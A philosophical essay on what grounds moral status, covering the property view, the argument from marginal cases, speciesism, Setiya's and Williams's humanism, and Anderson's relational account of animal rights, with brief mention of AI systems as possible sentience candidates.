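# Moral status, social context and shared concepts

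## Moral status and what might ground it

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Disputes over experiments on chimpanzees, the fate of frozen embryos or the killing of wolves that threaten livestock depend partly on what moral status these beings have. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being this status. Many trace it to the being's own properties, such as the capacity to suffer. Humanists, as the term is used here, think that being human counts in itself. A third group holds that what people owe to a being depends partly on its relations to others, on history, and on the practices and concepts through which they encounter it.

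The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains moral status in terms of reasons. If a dog has moral status, there is a reason, for the dog's own sake, not to make it suffer, whatever the consequences for anyone else. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, take this to mean that the dog's pain and pleasure must count toward that total. Most other philosophers mean something stronger. They think this reason can hold even when making the dog suffer would produce the best overall result, and that someone who ignores it without justification wrongs the dog.

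Wronging an animal is different from damaging its owner's property. Suppose someone poisons a neighbour's dog. The neighbour has suffered a loss, as if the poisoner had wrecked their car. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* uses this comparison to explain "indirect" theories, on which all duties concerning animals are duties to human beings. If the dog has moral status, the poisoner has also wronged the dog. If the dog were a stray that nobody owned or missed, this would be the only wrong. Immanuel Kant thought that a man who shoots a dog too old to work violates no duty to the dog, though he damages his own humanity and may become hard towards people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* objects that this leaves out the independent wrong to the animal itself.

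Full moral status is the highest degree of moral status, and people usually attribute it to all human beings. Its main component is a very strong presumption against interference, such as killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even to save several others with the same status. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help the being and to treat it fairly. Other considerations can override the presumption, perhaps when a very large number of lives is at stake, but even then there is something to regret. All who have full moral status have it equally, so killing a dull or bad-tempered person is as wrong as killing a clever and kind one. On a common view, a rabbit has some moral status, but less than full status.

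Reasons that come from moral status apply to everyone. A father has one reason not to kill his daughter that any stranger shares, and another that he has only because he is her father. Philosophers call the first agent-neutral and the second agent-relative, and only the first comes from the girl's moral status. A stronger reason to save one being than another also doesn't necessarily mean that it has higher status. If a rabbit loses far less by dying than a person does, that alone could explain why a rescuer should save the person first, even if the two had the same status.

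### The property view

Much of the literature uses a simple schema on which any being x has moral status if and only if x has P, where P is a property of x itself. This is the property view, which the philosopher James Rachels named moral individualism. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, defends a version on which P must be intrinsic, meaning that a being has it regardless of its relations to anything else. He accepts that relations matter morally. If a child is mine, I have a reason to look after her that a passer-by does not have, and so in his view her moral status cannot consist in her relation to me.

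The candidates for P differ mainly in how demanding they are. Kant proposed autonomy, the capacity to set one's own ends by reason. Other philosophers have proposed self-awareness, having plans for one's future, or the capacity to care about things rather than merely want them. Infants lack all of these, so some philosophers require only the potential to develop them. Joel Feinberg replied that a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the military. A criterion of potential also excludes people whose severe cognitive disabilities are permanent.

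Sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain, includes all of these people as long as they are conscious, and most animals. Utilitarians from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer have usually chosen this criterion. Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, proposed a somewhat more demanding one, being a "subject of a life" with beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future. Some recent writers prefer agency, the capacity to act, because they want status to include a claim to run one's own life as well as protection from suffering. The least demanding candidate is having a good of one's own that others can damage, which even a tree has. A philosopher can also use two criteria, for instance sentience for some status and self-awareness for full status.

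None of these fits ordinary opinion well. Most people believe that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities have full moral status and that most animals do not. McMahan, in *Challenges to Human Equality*, names two difficulties that this belief creates. The "separation problem" is to find a morally significant intrinsic difference between all human beings and all animals. The "equality problem" is to explain how all human beings can be equals when the psychological capacities of some are no higher than those of certain animals. A P that is undemanding enough to include all human beings also admits a great many animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the grounds of status concludes that no existing account has fully met the challenge.

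### The argument from marginal cases

Defenders of animals have turned the same mismatch into an argument. "Marginal cases" is the literature's unhappy label for infants, people with advanced dementia and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, sets the argument out as a claim about equal rights before rejecting it for leaving out the social conditions of rights. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

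1. Some human beings do not have, and cannot develop or recover, the capacities that distinguish most human adults from animals, such as autonomy.
2. These human beings nevertheless have rights, among them rights against being killed for food or used in disabling experiments.
3. Their rights must therefore rest on capacities that they do have, such as sentience and will.
4. Some animals have the same capacities to at least the same degree.
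5. Beings with the same morally relevant capacities have the same rights, whatever their species.
6. So those animals have the same rights as those human beings.

A weaker version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, concludes only that animals count for their own sake, and leaves open how much.

Steps 3 and 5 rely on the property view, so someone who thinks that a person's rights could rest on anything besides individual capacities need not accept either. Some critics object to an earlier step. The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that anyone can be certain that any given human has only the cognitive capacities of an animal. McMahan finds this hard to reconcile with what is known about brain development, since it would mean that no human brain falls between one incapable of consciousness and one with greater cognitive capacities than any other primate's.

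The argument requires consistency, which could be achieved either by raising the status of the animals or by lowering that of the human beings. McMahan accepts that if it is permissible to kill an animal with no special ties to anyone in order to save several people, it must also be permissible, other things being equal, to kill a human being with no greater capacities and no special ties for the same purpose. Almost everyone rejects this. The argument raises the status of the animals because its second step is that these human beings have rights. That step comes from a conviction that people hold more firmly than any theory of its grounds, not from the property view.

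The argument does not apply to the property of being human, which every infant has and no chimpanzee does. Defenders of animals accuse anyone who appeals to this property of speciesism, which is giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Richard Ryder coined the word in the 1970s while campaigning in Oxford, and Singer made it widely known. The charge rests on an analogy with racism. A racist gives more weight to the interests of his own race when interests clash, and a speciesist does the same for his own species. If race is morally irrelevant, they argue, so is species. Singer's principle of equal consideration does not require identical treatment. It allows someone to give more weight to a person's death than to a mouse's if the person has plans that death would cut off and the mouse has none, because this is a comparison of their interests.

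Whether speciesism in this sense is always wrong depends on whether species really is like race. The word "speciesism" does not settle that.

### Humanism and social accounts

Humanists deny the analogy. Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* (2019) defends the view that we have reason to care about human beings that does not extend to other animals, and that human beings have rights against us that animals lack. Bernard Williams had earlier argued that "it's a human being" can be a reason in its own right. The view is attractive because it implies that a child born with a severe cognitive disability has the same worth as anyone else, whether or not she has some hidden capacity. But humanists must explain how a fact that looks merely biological can matter so much.

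Social accounts of moral status include relational accounts, on which a being's relations with others help to ground its status. They also include conferral accounts, such as Suzy Killmister's, on which a community gives a status to the members of a category through its norms and institutions. Other philosophers, many of them influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, look to shared concepts, such as "human being" or "fellow creature", and to the customs in which people learn them.

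Some of these accounts also give human beings a special place, which makes them easy to confuse with humanism. Anderson thinks that a woman with profound dementia has a dignity that requires others to wash and dress her decently, and that spoon-feeding a dog as one might feed her would only make a mockery of the dog. But she explains this by what it takes to make a human body presentable in human society, where a system of meanings ranks human beings above animals. Cora Diamond, a philosopher in Wittgenstein's tradition, also says that merely being human has a role in moral thought, but she does not mean "human" in the biological sense. So a humanist and a social theorist can agree about how to treat the woman and disagree about why. Their disagreement starts to matter when customs change or when they meet a stranger who isn't human.

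### Four claims that are often run together

"Moral status depends on society" can mean at least four things.

**Everyone agrees that beliefs about moral status vary with time and place.** *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) points out that most ordinary members of slave-owning societies would have rejected the idea that all adult human beings have equal status. The chapter also insists that those societies were wrong, because the people they enslaved had equal status all along. A defender of the property view can accept every such example, since beliefs about status can change while the status itself stays the same.

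**The content of a being's rights depends on context.** In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka give all sentient animals the same basic rights against killing, torture and confinement, and add others depending on how each kind of animal lives with humans. Domesticated animals would have something like citizenship, with medical care and protection from harm, while wild animals would have sovereignty over their territory. Custom can matter too. McMahan recalls Herodotus's story of the Greeks, who burned their dead, and the Callatians, who ate their dead fathers. Each group was horrified by the other's practice, but both may have been showing respect. All of this is also compatible with the property view, as long as P explains why the being has any claim to respect at all.

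**Having status at all depends on relations.** This view challenges the schema itself. Anderson writes that animals' moral considerability "depends, deeply, on the kind of relations they can have with us". Her example is vermin. A rat may be as clever as a pet, but it cannot adjust its behaviour to human interests, and she concludes that people owe it much less. She would not allow anyone to torture rats for fun, though, so people still owe them something. Her case therefore bears more directly on how much status a creature has than on whether it has any.

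**Status depends on shared concepts and practices.** On Diamond's view, having duties to human beings helps form the concept of a human being, and people learn the difference between human beings and animals partly by sitting at a table where they eat the animals. Concepts differ from relations, which can exist without anyone having a concept of them. A mother, for example, is related to her child whatever her society thinks about motherhood. A concept can also apply to beings with whom nobody has a particular relation, such as an unidentified corpse.

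The evidence for the first two claims is good, but without further argument it does not support the other two, as writers sometimes assume it does. Slaveholders' denial that slaves were their equals is evidence about slaveholders, not about the moral status of slaves. Similarly, a pet has a claim to be fed that a wild dolphin lacks, but both animals could still have moral status because they can suffer.

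### What guidance would require

An account of moral status might be true but of little use to someone who has to decide what to do. An account that gives normative guidance helps such a person decide, including in cases that no practice yet covers. Giving this guidance requires at least four things.

The account has to yield judgments about new cases. Stephen Mulhall, another philosopher in Wittgenstein's tradition, holds that once people see animals as fellow creatures, the worst excesses of factory farming are clear enough. McMahan asks what follows for the lesser excesses, or for farms that are not factory farms, and finds no answer.

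Moral status also has to give reasons to people who have no tie to the being that has it. McMahan tests this with a Martian who can act morally. If a human infant matters only because other human beings are related to her, the Martian has at most an indirect reason to spare her, like the reason to spare somebody's pet. The property view passes this test easily, but it is less clear whether relational accounts must fail it. Bell (2023), in *Against Moral Individualism*, argues that neither of the two main ways of separating agent-neutral from agent-relative reasons rules out agent-neutral reasons that come from relations. For instance, it is a relational fact that a child is someone's daughter, and a stranger might also have reason to respond to that fact.

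Anyone who attributes moral status to both animals and ecosystems also has to say which takes priority when they conflict. Feral pigs, for example, are destroying rainforest in Hawaii. Anderson describes how environmentalists would hunt them down, while defenders of animal rights would object that this violates the pigs' right to life. Philosophers who ground the moral status of ecosystems in their naturalness or beauty have mostly not said how to settle such conflicts.

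Finally, the account must let people discover that they have been wrong. McMahan objects that if a practice is enough to confer status, whatever people collectively do justifies itself. People with severe cognitive disabilities would then have had a lower status when societies shut them away in dismal institutions, and he thinks they obviously did not.

These requirements matter most for beings that we have no settled practice for treating. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* lists several, some still hypothetical: chimeras that combine human and animal material, human brain organoids (small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory), cyborgs, enhanced "post-humans", minds uploaded to a computer, and AI systems. McMahan's example is a "superchimp", a chimpanzee that acquires the mind of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. Several of these beings belong to no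 species, so a rule that only members of certain species can have moral status would exclude them however sophisticated their minds were.

On the property view, settling such cases means finding out whether the being has P, which is difficult. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, report that philosophers still disagree about whether consciousness is necessary or sufficient for moral status, and that there is no agreed test for consciousness. They discuss Jonathan Birch's "sentience candidates", systems whose sentience is a realistic enough possibility that policy-makers would be irresponsible to ignore it. Birch's candidates include all adult insects, some brain organoids and AI systems with certain computational features.

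A moral principle can also give a clear verdict that is hard to accept. Suppose that moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity. With about 10¹⁹ insects alive, their combined claim would equal that of ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether to put the insects first or reject the principle.

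## Why being human might matter in itself

Kieran Setiya and Bernard Williams explain in different ways why being human might matter in itself. Setiya attributes an equal and distinctive worth to all human beings. Williams (2008), in *The Human Prejudice*, claims only that human beings matter more to one another than other creatures do. (Neither has in mind the secular movement that opposes religion, or the humanism of Karl Marx and Frantz Fanon, which was a demand for liberation.)

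### Equal interests and normal capacities

The view Setiya defends in *Humanism* conflicts with Singer's principle of equal consideration, the principle that like interests count equally whoever has them. But it is not clear that this principle can refute a humanist. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) doubts Singer's charge of speciesism, which he had long found compelling. One reason is that interests can be "like" each other in two senses.

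Suppose a man and a dog have equally bad toothache. Singer's principle is that like interests deserve equal weight. If two interests are alike whenever they make the same difference to the welfare of those who have them, the principle requires us to give both toothaches the same weight, which a humanist denies. If two interests are alike only when they are alike in every morally relevant way, a humanist can accept the principle and say that the toothaches differ, because one of them is a human being's. Either way, Singer needs a further argument that being human is morally irrelevant.

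Kagan thinks that most people hold a view he calls modal personism and are not really speciesists. He puts this view forward tentatively, and he doesn't become a humanist. In this literature, a "person" is a being of any species with capacities such as rationality and self-awareness. Modal personism gives weight to whether a being could have been a person. A woman with a severe congenital cognitive disability could have been one if her brain had developed differently, but a rabbit could not. The obvious explanation is that human beings normally develop these capacities and rabbits don't.

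This would give the woman a higher status than the rabbit, but what is normal for a species seems a poor explanation of why she matters. Figdor (2020), in *The Psychological Speciesism of Humanism*, points out that calling some human beings "normal" and others "severely disabled" only describes how a capacity is distributed among human beings. It doesn't explain why a capacity that other people have should raise the status of someone who lacks it. What is normal could also change. If gene editing gave most chimpanzees the mind of McMahan's superchimp, an untreated chimpanzee would, on this view, gain status because other chimpanzees' brains had changed.

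On Setiya's view, the woman is as much a human being as her doctor, and that is enough to give her rights. Nobody has to ask what her brain might have become. Setiya therefore doesn't need the third step of the argument from marginal cases, the claim that her rights must rest on capacities she has. He thinks humanism protects people with severe cognitive disabilities because their moral status doesn't depend on passing any test of capacity.

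### Which concept of a human being

It would be odd if a genome gave someone moral rights. According to Figdor, Setiya avoids saying this by using a concept of a human being that isn't biological. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, makes a similar move on Williams's behalf. He thinks that the relevant concept is the ordinary one of a kind to which we belong, which people had long before they knew about genes and which already contains evaluations. (Diamond also starts from the ordinary concept, though she gives a different account of its importance.)

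Grau uses this to answer the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who holds that species is morally arbitrary. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, so he concludes that species membership doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that we would still think of the silicon people as human, so the example shows only that the biologist's notion of species doesn't matter. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau credits her with suggesting that Williams was not using a simple biological concept.

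The ordinary concept of a human being is narrower in one respect than the biological adjective "human". A human embryo is certainly human, but a humanist can deny that it is already a human being. Williams recalls that the philosopher Jonathan Glover once infuriated a pro-life campaigner by remarking that he would have a complaint if someone promised him a chicken dinner and served an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

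Figdor thinks an ordinary concept is too unreliable for Setiya's purpose. People have often inferred from superficial features that non-white people, deformed infants and disabled people had inferior minds, and classed them as animals, demons or subhumans. A concept that followed such attitudes would exclude many of the people Setiya wants to protect.

A humanist would naturally reply that these people applied the concept wrongly, and that a slave was a human being whatever her owner thought. But the humanist then has to say what made the owner wrong. Biology would provide a clear standard, since the slave had human parents, and a humanist could use it to determine who is human without claiming that it explains why being human matters. Grau's silicon people would then not be human. A standard based on whether we would all recognise someone as one of us would include them, but slave-owners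 abused that standard. Setiya needs a concept that doesn't depend on people's prejudices but is more than a biological classification, and neither standard provides this by itself.

### Important to us

Williams begins by rejecting the idea that human beings could pass or fail a test of cosmic significance. If the universe has no point of view, our activities can be neither important nor unimportant from it. They have or lack significance only from our own point of view, at least until we meet someone else whose view we could respect. Renaissance humanists, by contrast, mostly assumed that human beings had a definite importance in the scheme of things, and some celebrated human excellence. Martin Luther thought human beings wretched, but even for him their fall was a central concern of God's. Bertrand Russell dwelt on the tininess of the earth, but he still seemed to think that human beings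 had failed a test of cosmic significance.

From our point of view, human beings matter more than other creatures. When people hear that human beings are in a burning building, they do whatever they can to rescue them, without asking what those inside are like. Williams thinks this implies nothing about what matters to the universe.

Critics will still want a reason for preferring human beings, and Williams asks them to justify their own preference in return. Many of them are "personists", who think that what matters is the capacities of persons, such as self-awareness and rationality. If they say that we value these capacities, this is true, but we also value human beings. If they say that it is simply better for such capacities to exist, they are appealing to cosmic importance again. Williams adds that the diversity of insects is among the most spectacular products of evolution, yet nobody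 treats this as an argument against insecticide.

According to Grau, Savulescu answers that a personist need not believe in a cosmic order, because the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Williams denied that there are reasons of this kind, which philosophers call external reasons. He thought that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what already motivates her. Grau points out that even if Savulescu is right about external reasons, there could be an external reason to care about human beings. But it is easier to see how pain could give others such a reason, because a toothache is bad for the dog that has it. Being human isn't good or bad for anyone in this way.

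Williams also attacks the ideal observer, who takes in all the world's suffering impartially. Many utilitarians use this figure to correct for bias. Williams thinks that really taking in all that suffering would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take in happiness too. Grau doubts that happiness could compensate for so much torment. Grau's doubt doesn't seem to help Williams much, though, because a doctor can treat the patients in most pain first without feeling their pain, and an impartial observer could presumably respond to suffering without feeling it too.

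### The analogy with racism

Williams thinks that the human prejudice, if it is one, has a different structure from racism. Racists have seldom treated "he's black" as a reason in itself. They either discriminated without saying why or, when pressed for a justification, made false claims about intelligence or character. By contrast, people openly support human rights, and they offer "it's a human being" as a reason without adding anything about language or culture. Williams concedes that this doesn't prove that the preference is innocent. Savulescu objects that a racist could also treat race as a basic reason. This is correct, so the difference in structure is better evidence about the history of racism than about whether favouring humans is justified.

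Williams also argues that the only question about other animals is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this about black people would already be prejudiced, because black people can answer back and demand justifications of their own. This is a real difference between animals and oppressed human groups. But infants cannot answer back either, and nobody thinks this lowers their status.

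Cushing (2003), in *Against "Humanism"*, argues that the analogy between racism and speciesism holds as long as one compares similar forms of each. He defines humanism as the view that all and only innocent human beings are moral persons, meaning beings with a certain basic set of rights. His counterexample is E.T., the film alien, who is rational and sentient but not human. Most of the students he has asked agree that killing E.T. would be as wrong as killing an innocent human adult. He concludes that denying E.T. these rights because of his species would be just like denying them to a human being because of her race.

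This refutes the claim that only human beings can be persons, but it could still be true that all human beings are persons. Being born in the United States is enough to make someone a citizen, even though other people become citizens by naturalisation. In the same way, being human could be enough for full moral status even if E.T. has it for some other reason. Setiya and Williams need only this weaker claim to defend the full moral status of a woman with a severe cognitive disability.

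Cushing thinks favouring human beings in this weaker way is still arbitrary. He imagines that moral agents have rights automatically and can grant them to others, as citizens decide whom to naturalise. They might admit human babies and exclude chimpanzees. But one of them could propose admitting only white babies, on the grounds that none of the babies had a claim to begin with. Cushing argues that if we reject this proposal, we should also reject favouring babies for being human.

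A humanist can reply that the babies already have full moral status, so the agents have none to grant, and that the proposal wrongs the excluded babies because they are human beings. Accounts on which "human" is a social kind are more exposed to the objection. Setiya believes that humanism is the basis of the most compelling objections to racism. The proposal doesn't support that claim, since the babies are all sentient and Singer could condemn it just as firmly. But it does show that a humanist has a principled objection to racism, so accepting a preference for humans doesn't commit anyone to a racial preference.

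### Whether evolution undermines humanism

Figdor mainly argues against humanists who try to justify the special status of human beings by their superior minds. She relies on Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is admiration for particular merits, such as a genius's intelligence, and people deserve different amounts of it. Recognition respect is owed equally to all persons, and Figdor equates it with moral status. We admire a dog's sense of smell without thinking that it gives the dog a higher moral status than ours, and she asks why a cognitive ability should be different.

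Her example is episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's own life. Psychologists once treated it as a human ability by definition. They now define it in terms that could apply to any species and test for it in animals such as scrub jays, which hide food and return for it later. If these tests show that human memory is superior because it covers many kinds of event, while the jay's covers only hidden food, Figdor thinks this would justify only more admiration for human memory. Biologists have abandoned the *scala naturae*, the old ladder of nature with humanity near the top, so anyone who infers from an evolved ability that one kind of life is worth more than another is assuming the conclusion.

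Williams would agree with much of this, since he denies that language, culture or technology could justify our preference for human beings. Showing that they can't is therefore no objection to him, or to Setiya if he grounds the status of human beings in their being human. So Figdor needs her separate objection about dehumanisation.

Figdor's argument may also rule out too much, because the capacity to suffer evolved as well. If no evolved capacity could justify a difference in moral status, it would be hard to explain why a mouse has a status that a fern lacks. How a capacity arose doesn't determine whether it matters. Figdor is more convincing when she says that being unique, or highest on some scale, isn't enough to make a capacity matter morally.

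### Superior aliens

Human beings have never had to deal with another species that could argue with them, but Williams imagines the arrival of aliens who could. If the aliens wanted to eat us, he thinks it would be crazy to debate their rights and that we should simply defend ourselves. In a harder case, they are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture is destructive, and they propose to rid us of this attachment painlessly.

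Some human beings would collaborate and others would resist, perhaps under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters would be making an ethical appeal to loyalty to their species. In his view, we already rely on this loyalty whenever we give human beings special consideration. We don't have to spell it out, because no other species on earth can appeal to its own loyalty. He accepts that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence, and that critics of speciesism are often right about particular ways of treating animals.

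Williams then supposes that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, conclude that this part of the universe will not improve until we are gone. People who reject every preference for their own species might have to agree, since any reluctance could be one more self-serving prejudice. Williams ends by asking, "Which side are you on?" Singer replies, in a passage Grau quotes, that he is on the side that does what is right. He finds it far-fetched that removing our species could ever be the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, but if it were, he thinks we should reject the instinct to side with our tribe.

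Most people will find this hard to accept, but they can reject it without appealing to species loyalty. They could hold that no innocent person of any species may be killed to improve the universe. This principle is compatible with the property view and would justify resisting the aliens. It would also forbid humans to exterminate a peaceful alien species to improve the world. Williams's case is therefore a stronger objection to judging everything by its overall results than to the property view.

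It is also unclear what reason Williams could give the aliens to spare us. Human beings matter more to us, but that is no reason for an alien, who presumably has a loyalty of its own. Williams allows that we might share some principles with aliens, though these might support only a non-aggression pact and living apart. His humanism therefore has trouble giving McMahan's Martian a reason not to kill a human infant. Setiya's claim that human beings have a distinctive worth looks more promising, because it seems that a Martian could also recognise that worth. But he presents the special rights of human beings as rights against "us", and a humanist would have to argue that they also bind non-humans.

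### What ordinary and enhanced beings would owe each other

A rational stranger might also be descended from us. Savulescu argues that we would have duties to radically enhanced human beings and to "posthumans", because what matters is being a person. He also leans towards the view that moral status comes in degrees. Grau reports that Savulescu accepts that on his version of personism smarter people have more of a right to live, and that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

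If moral status rises with intelligence, enhanced beings could owe ordinary human beings less than they owe each other. A personist can avoid this by treating personhood as a threshold, above which everyone has the same status however intelligent they are. Setiya's humanism also protects ordinary people from a ranking by intelligence, at least if the enhanced beings are still human. If they have changed so much that they are no longer human, the humanist needs another basis for their status, since it would be strange if a woman's granddaughter lacked the worth her grandmother had merely because the granddaughter was more capable.

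Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, look for a weaker preference for human beings that a personist could accept. They compare it to saving one's brother from drowning instead of two strangers. In their first case, a rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human being or a benevolent extraterrestrial who is a person. They think she must save the extraterrestrial. In the second case, the human being is also a person, and they find it plausible that the rescuer may save the human being.

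People could also invoke partiality to excuse racism, so Pugh and colleagues have to explain what makes this attachment a good one. They suggest that only humans share the history in which our species developed the capacities that distinguish it from other animals. Such reasons would be weak and count only after a rescuer had met her duties to all persons. They call this a sketch and admit that it might be a form of speciesism.

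Their first case doesn't show that personhood always comes first. Rescuing someone who will never be conscious again may do nothing for her, and that is a reason to save the extraterrestrial whatever one thinks about persons. If the human being were a conscious woman with a severe cognitive disability, frightened by the fire, many people would no longer be sure that the rescuer should leave her. A strict ranking of persons above non-persons implies that the rescuer should leave her. A partiality toward humans that always yields to personhood therefore gives up the protection that made humanism attractive.

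Enhanced descendants of human beings would share almost all of our history, including the development of language and culture, while extraterrestrials would share none of it. If shared history justifies partiality, ordinary human beings would have some reason to favour their enhanced descendants over extraterrestrials, and the descendants would have the same kind of reason to favour us, whether or not anyone still called them human.

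## How social relations and history shape what a being is owed

Pugh and colleagues used shared history to explain why people might favour one another. Elizabeth Anderson gives relations and history a larger role. She thinks they help determine which rights a creature has, so two creatures with equally capable minds can have different rights.

Anderson comes to this view because she partly agrees with three movements that conflict with one another. Supporters of animal welfare want to reduce suffering overall, so they could accept dreadful experiments on a few thousand chimpanzees if the resulting drugs saved millions of people from AIDS. Supporters of animal rights would forbid the experiments. Environmentalists care mainly about species and ecosystems, and would kill Australia's rabbits, with a virus if necessary, to save plants the rabbits are driving to extinction. A few defenders of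 animal rights would even eliminate predators because of the suffering they cause, if someone found a painless way to limit the prey population. Anderson thinks each movement has found something of real value, but none has derived from it a principle of action that does justice to what the others value.

Her main target is the argument from marginal cases, which she tests on examples where she thinks it gives the wrong answer.

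### Language, food and vermin

Suppose chimpanzees and parrots can learn as much language as a toddler, and a girl with a cognitive disability can never learn more than that. The girl has a moral right to language teaching. If rights followed directly from capacities, a parrot would have the same right, which Anderson finds absurd.

A defender of animals can reply that interests matter here, not just capacities. Parrots get along well without human language, but the girl has to live among people, and being able to say so little is a grave disadvantage to her. She therefore has a much stronger interest in lessons than the parrot, although both could learn the same amount. Anderson thinks this reply is partly right, but anyone who makes it must accept that what is good for an individual depends on the normal life of its species as well as on its own capacities.

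The defender of animals may not have to concede this. McMahan, in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, questions the common assumption that a chimpanzee with a good life for a chimpanzee is well off, while a human being with the same capacities and quality of life is badly off. He allows, though, that limited capacities can make a human being dependent on others when an animal with similar capacities would be well adapted to survive. That seems enough to explain the girl's claim. She needs words because the people who look after her use them. A parrot that has lived alone in someone's flat since it hatched may also need some way to communicate with its owner. So the case refutes anyone who derives rights directly from capacities, but a more careful defender of the property view could say that every sentient being has a claim to what it needs, and that its needs depend partly on where it lives.

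Anderson's next case is harder to explain in this way. Toddlers have a right to food, shelter and love from human society. Dolphins and great apes may have minds at least as capable as a toddler's, but human provision would usually be bad for them. Anderson accepts the theory of "behavioural needs", on which a scavenger's good includes foraging for food as well as eating it. Bears get bored in zoos, and she thinks the rangers in Yellowstone National Park were right to stop feeding the grizzlies. She then considers a pod of wild dolphins whose usual food suddenly runs out, so that they need food from people as badly as any toddler does and will starve without it.

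Anderson thinks people might have good reasons to feed the dolphins. Environmentalists might want to preserve the pod, and anyone might act out of sympathy. But she denies that each dolphin has a right to be fed. Similarly, people must protect a child from a wolf but need not protect a deer. Tom Regan argued that the deer has no claim to protection because the wolf, which is not a moral agent, does nothing wrong. Anderson answers that a wolf also does nothing wrong when it attacks a child.

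Anderson argues that rights to provision come with membership in a society. Every society undertakes to provide for its members, and in doing so it settles who must provide what for whom. A right against attack needs no such arrangement, because everyone can respect it by not attacking. A child born to a member is also a member, whatever her capacities. Pets, farm animals and zoo animals become members when people take them in and leave them with no other way to live. An owner who lets a dog starve is guilty of cruelty, even though nobody has to feed a wolf that may be at least as intelligent. Other rights also depend on an animal's place in society. For example, only a house-trained pet may roam the house, but nobody concludes that it is morally superior to a caged pet. *Moral Individualism, Moral Relationalism, and Obligations to Non‐human Animals* therefore classes Anderson with Clare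 Palmer, another philosopher who argues that our duties to assist animals depend on our relations with them.

This explains well why owners have duties that passers-by lack, but it explains the dolphins' lack of a right less well. Suppose a shipwrecked stranger washes up on a remote beach. No institution has given anyone the job of looking after her, but whoever finds her plainly owes her water. If the only people near the dolphins are a fishing crew with fish to spare, it is just as obvious who could help them. So the dolphins' lack of a right can't be due only to the lack of an arrangement for looking after them. Anderson could say that the stranger already belongs to human society and the dolphins don't, but then membership no longer depends on any actual division of labour and starts to look the same as being human.

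The third case concerns rats and mice in the home. They have beliefs, desires and a will, so on Regan's view they have a right to life, and a family that poisons them violates that right. The family cannot put them outside either, because these species live off human households and would die in the fields.

Many sceptics about animal rights say that only beings who can reason with us about the terms of living together have rights. Anderson thinks this requirement is too strict. Drawing on the writings of the animal trainer Vicki Hearne, she says that dogs and horses can learn to adjust to the people they live with, and she thinks this give and take is what matters. House rats can't adjust to us in this way. A family that granted them full rights would have to accommodate them for ever and get nothing in return, which Anderson compares to surrendering in a war. She thinks nobody could reasonably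 demand this. In her view, the family may therefore kill the rats, even painfully if there is no other way, and perhaps owes it to the other members of the household to do so.

Anderson doubts that the family's interests outweigh those of the rats. Except during a plague, rats seldom threaten anyone's life, and droppings in the bedroom are surely less bad than a painful death. Someone who weighed everyone's interests impartially would have to let the rats stay. A consistent defender of animals could accept this conclusion and tell the family to put up with the rats or find a gentler way to get rid of them. But anyone who thinks the family may use poison needs a justification other than the size of the interests.

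### Four conditions

Anderson draws four conditions from these cases:

1. A creature can have rights beyond protection from wanton cruelty only if peace is possible between it and those whom the rights would bind. Cooperative living, captivity or separate habitats can each secure this peace.
2. A creature can have a right to positive provision of the means of life only if human society has actually incorporated it.
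3. A creature can have a right to incorporation into human society only if life with humans is necessary to it.
4. A creature can have a claim against incorporation only if life in human society would be bad for it.

A dog can meet the first three conditions. A wild dolphin meets the first and fourth, so it may have a right to be left alone but no right to be fed. House rats do not meet the first. Anderson remarks that the fourth condition makes many wild animals eligible for a right that no human has, since no human would be better off outside human society.

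The first condition leaves unclear how much people must do to make peace possible. If captivity counts as peace, a family could have peace with its rats by trapping them alive and caging them for the rest of their lives, though this would be expensive and a nuisance. Anderson must mean that peace has to be possible without placing an unreasonable burden on people. How much of a burden is reasonable presumably depends on how much a rat's life matters, which the condition was supposed to help settle.

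Human beings can also be dangerous and unable to change. Suppose a brain disease makes a man attack everyone who comes near him. Society would confine him, at great expense, and nobody would say that he had lost his right to life. Anderson can reply that confining him makes peace with him possible. She also holds that human beings are by nature fit to live with one another, and that they become enemies because of social identities, such as slave and slave owner or Nazi and Jew, which they can and should discard. A rat can't stop being a rat, and this difference is one of her reasons for denying that speciesism is like racism. But the man can't discard his disease either. If he keeps his right to life because human beings can normally live in peace, Anderson is relying on what is normal for a species, as Kagan's modal personism does, and she must explain why other people's abilities should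 count in his favour.

### Rights that became possible

Whether peace is possible also depends on how people live. Hunter-gatherers could not have survived without hunting, nor nomadic herders without killing their animals. Anderson accepts Jared Diamond's account of the rise of civilisation, in which societies depended on animals for food, clothing, transport and energy. She concludes that for most of human history the social conditions for granting animals substantial rights did not exist. Some societies still have no alternative to hunting and herding, and more societies can survive only by taking over the habitats of wild animals. Where people can live without these practices, she thinks they have compelling reasons to recognise rights that nobody could have recognised before.

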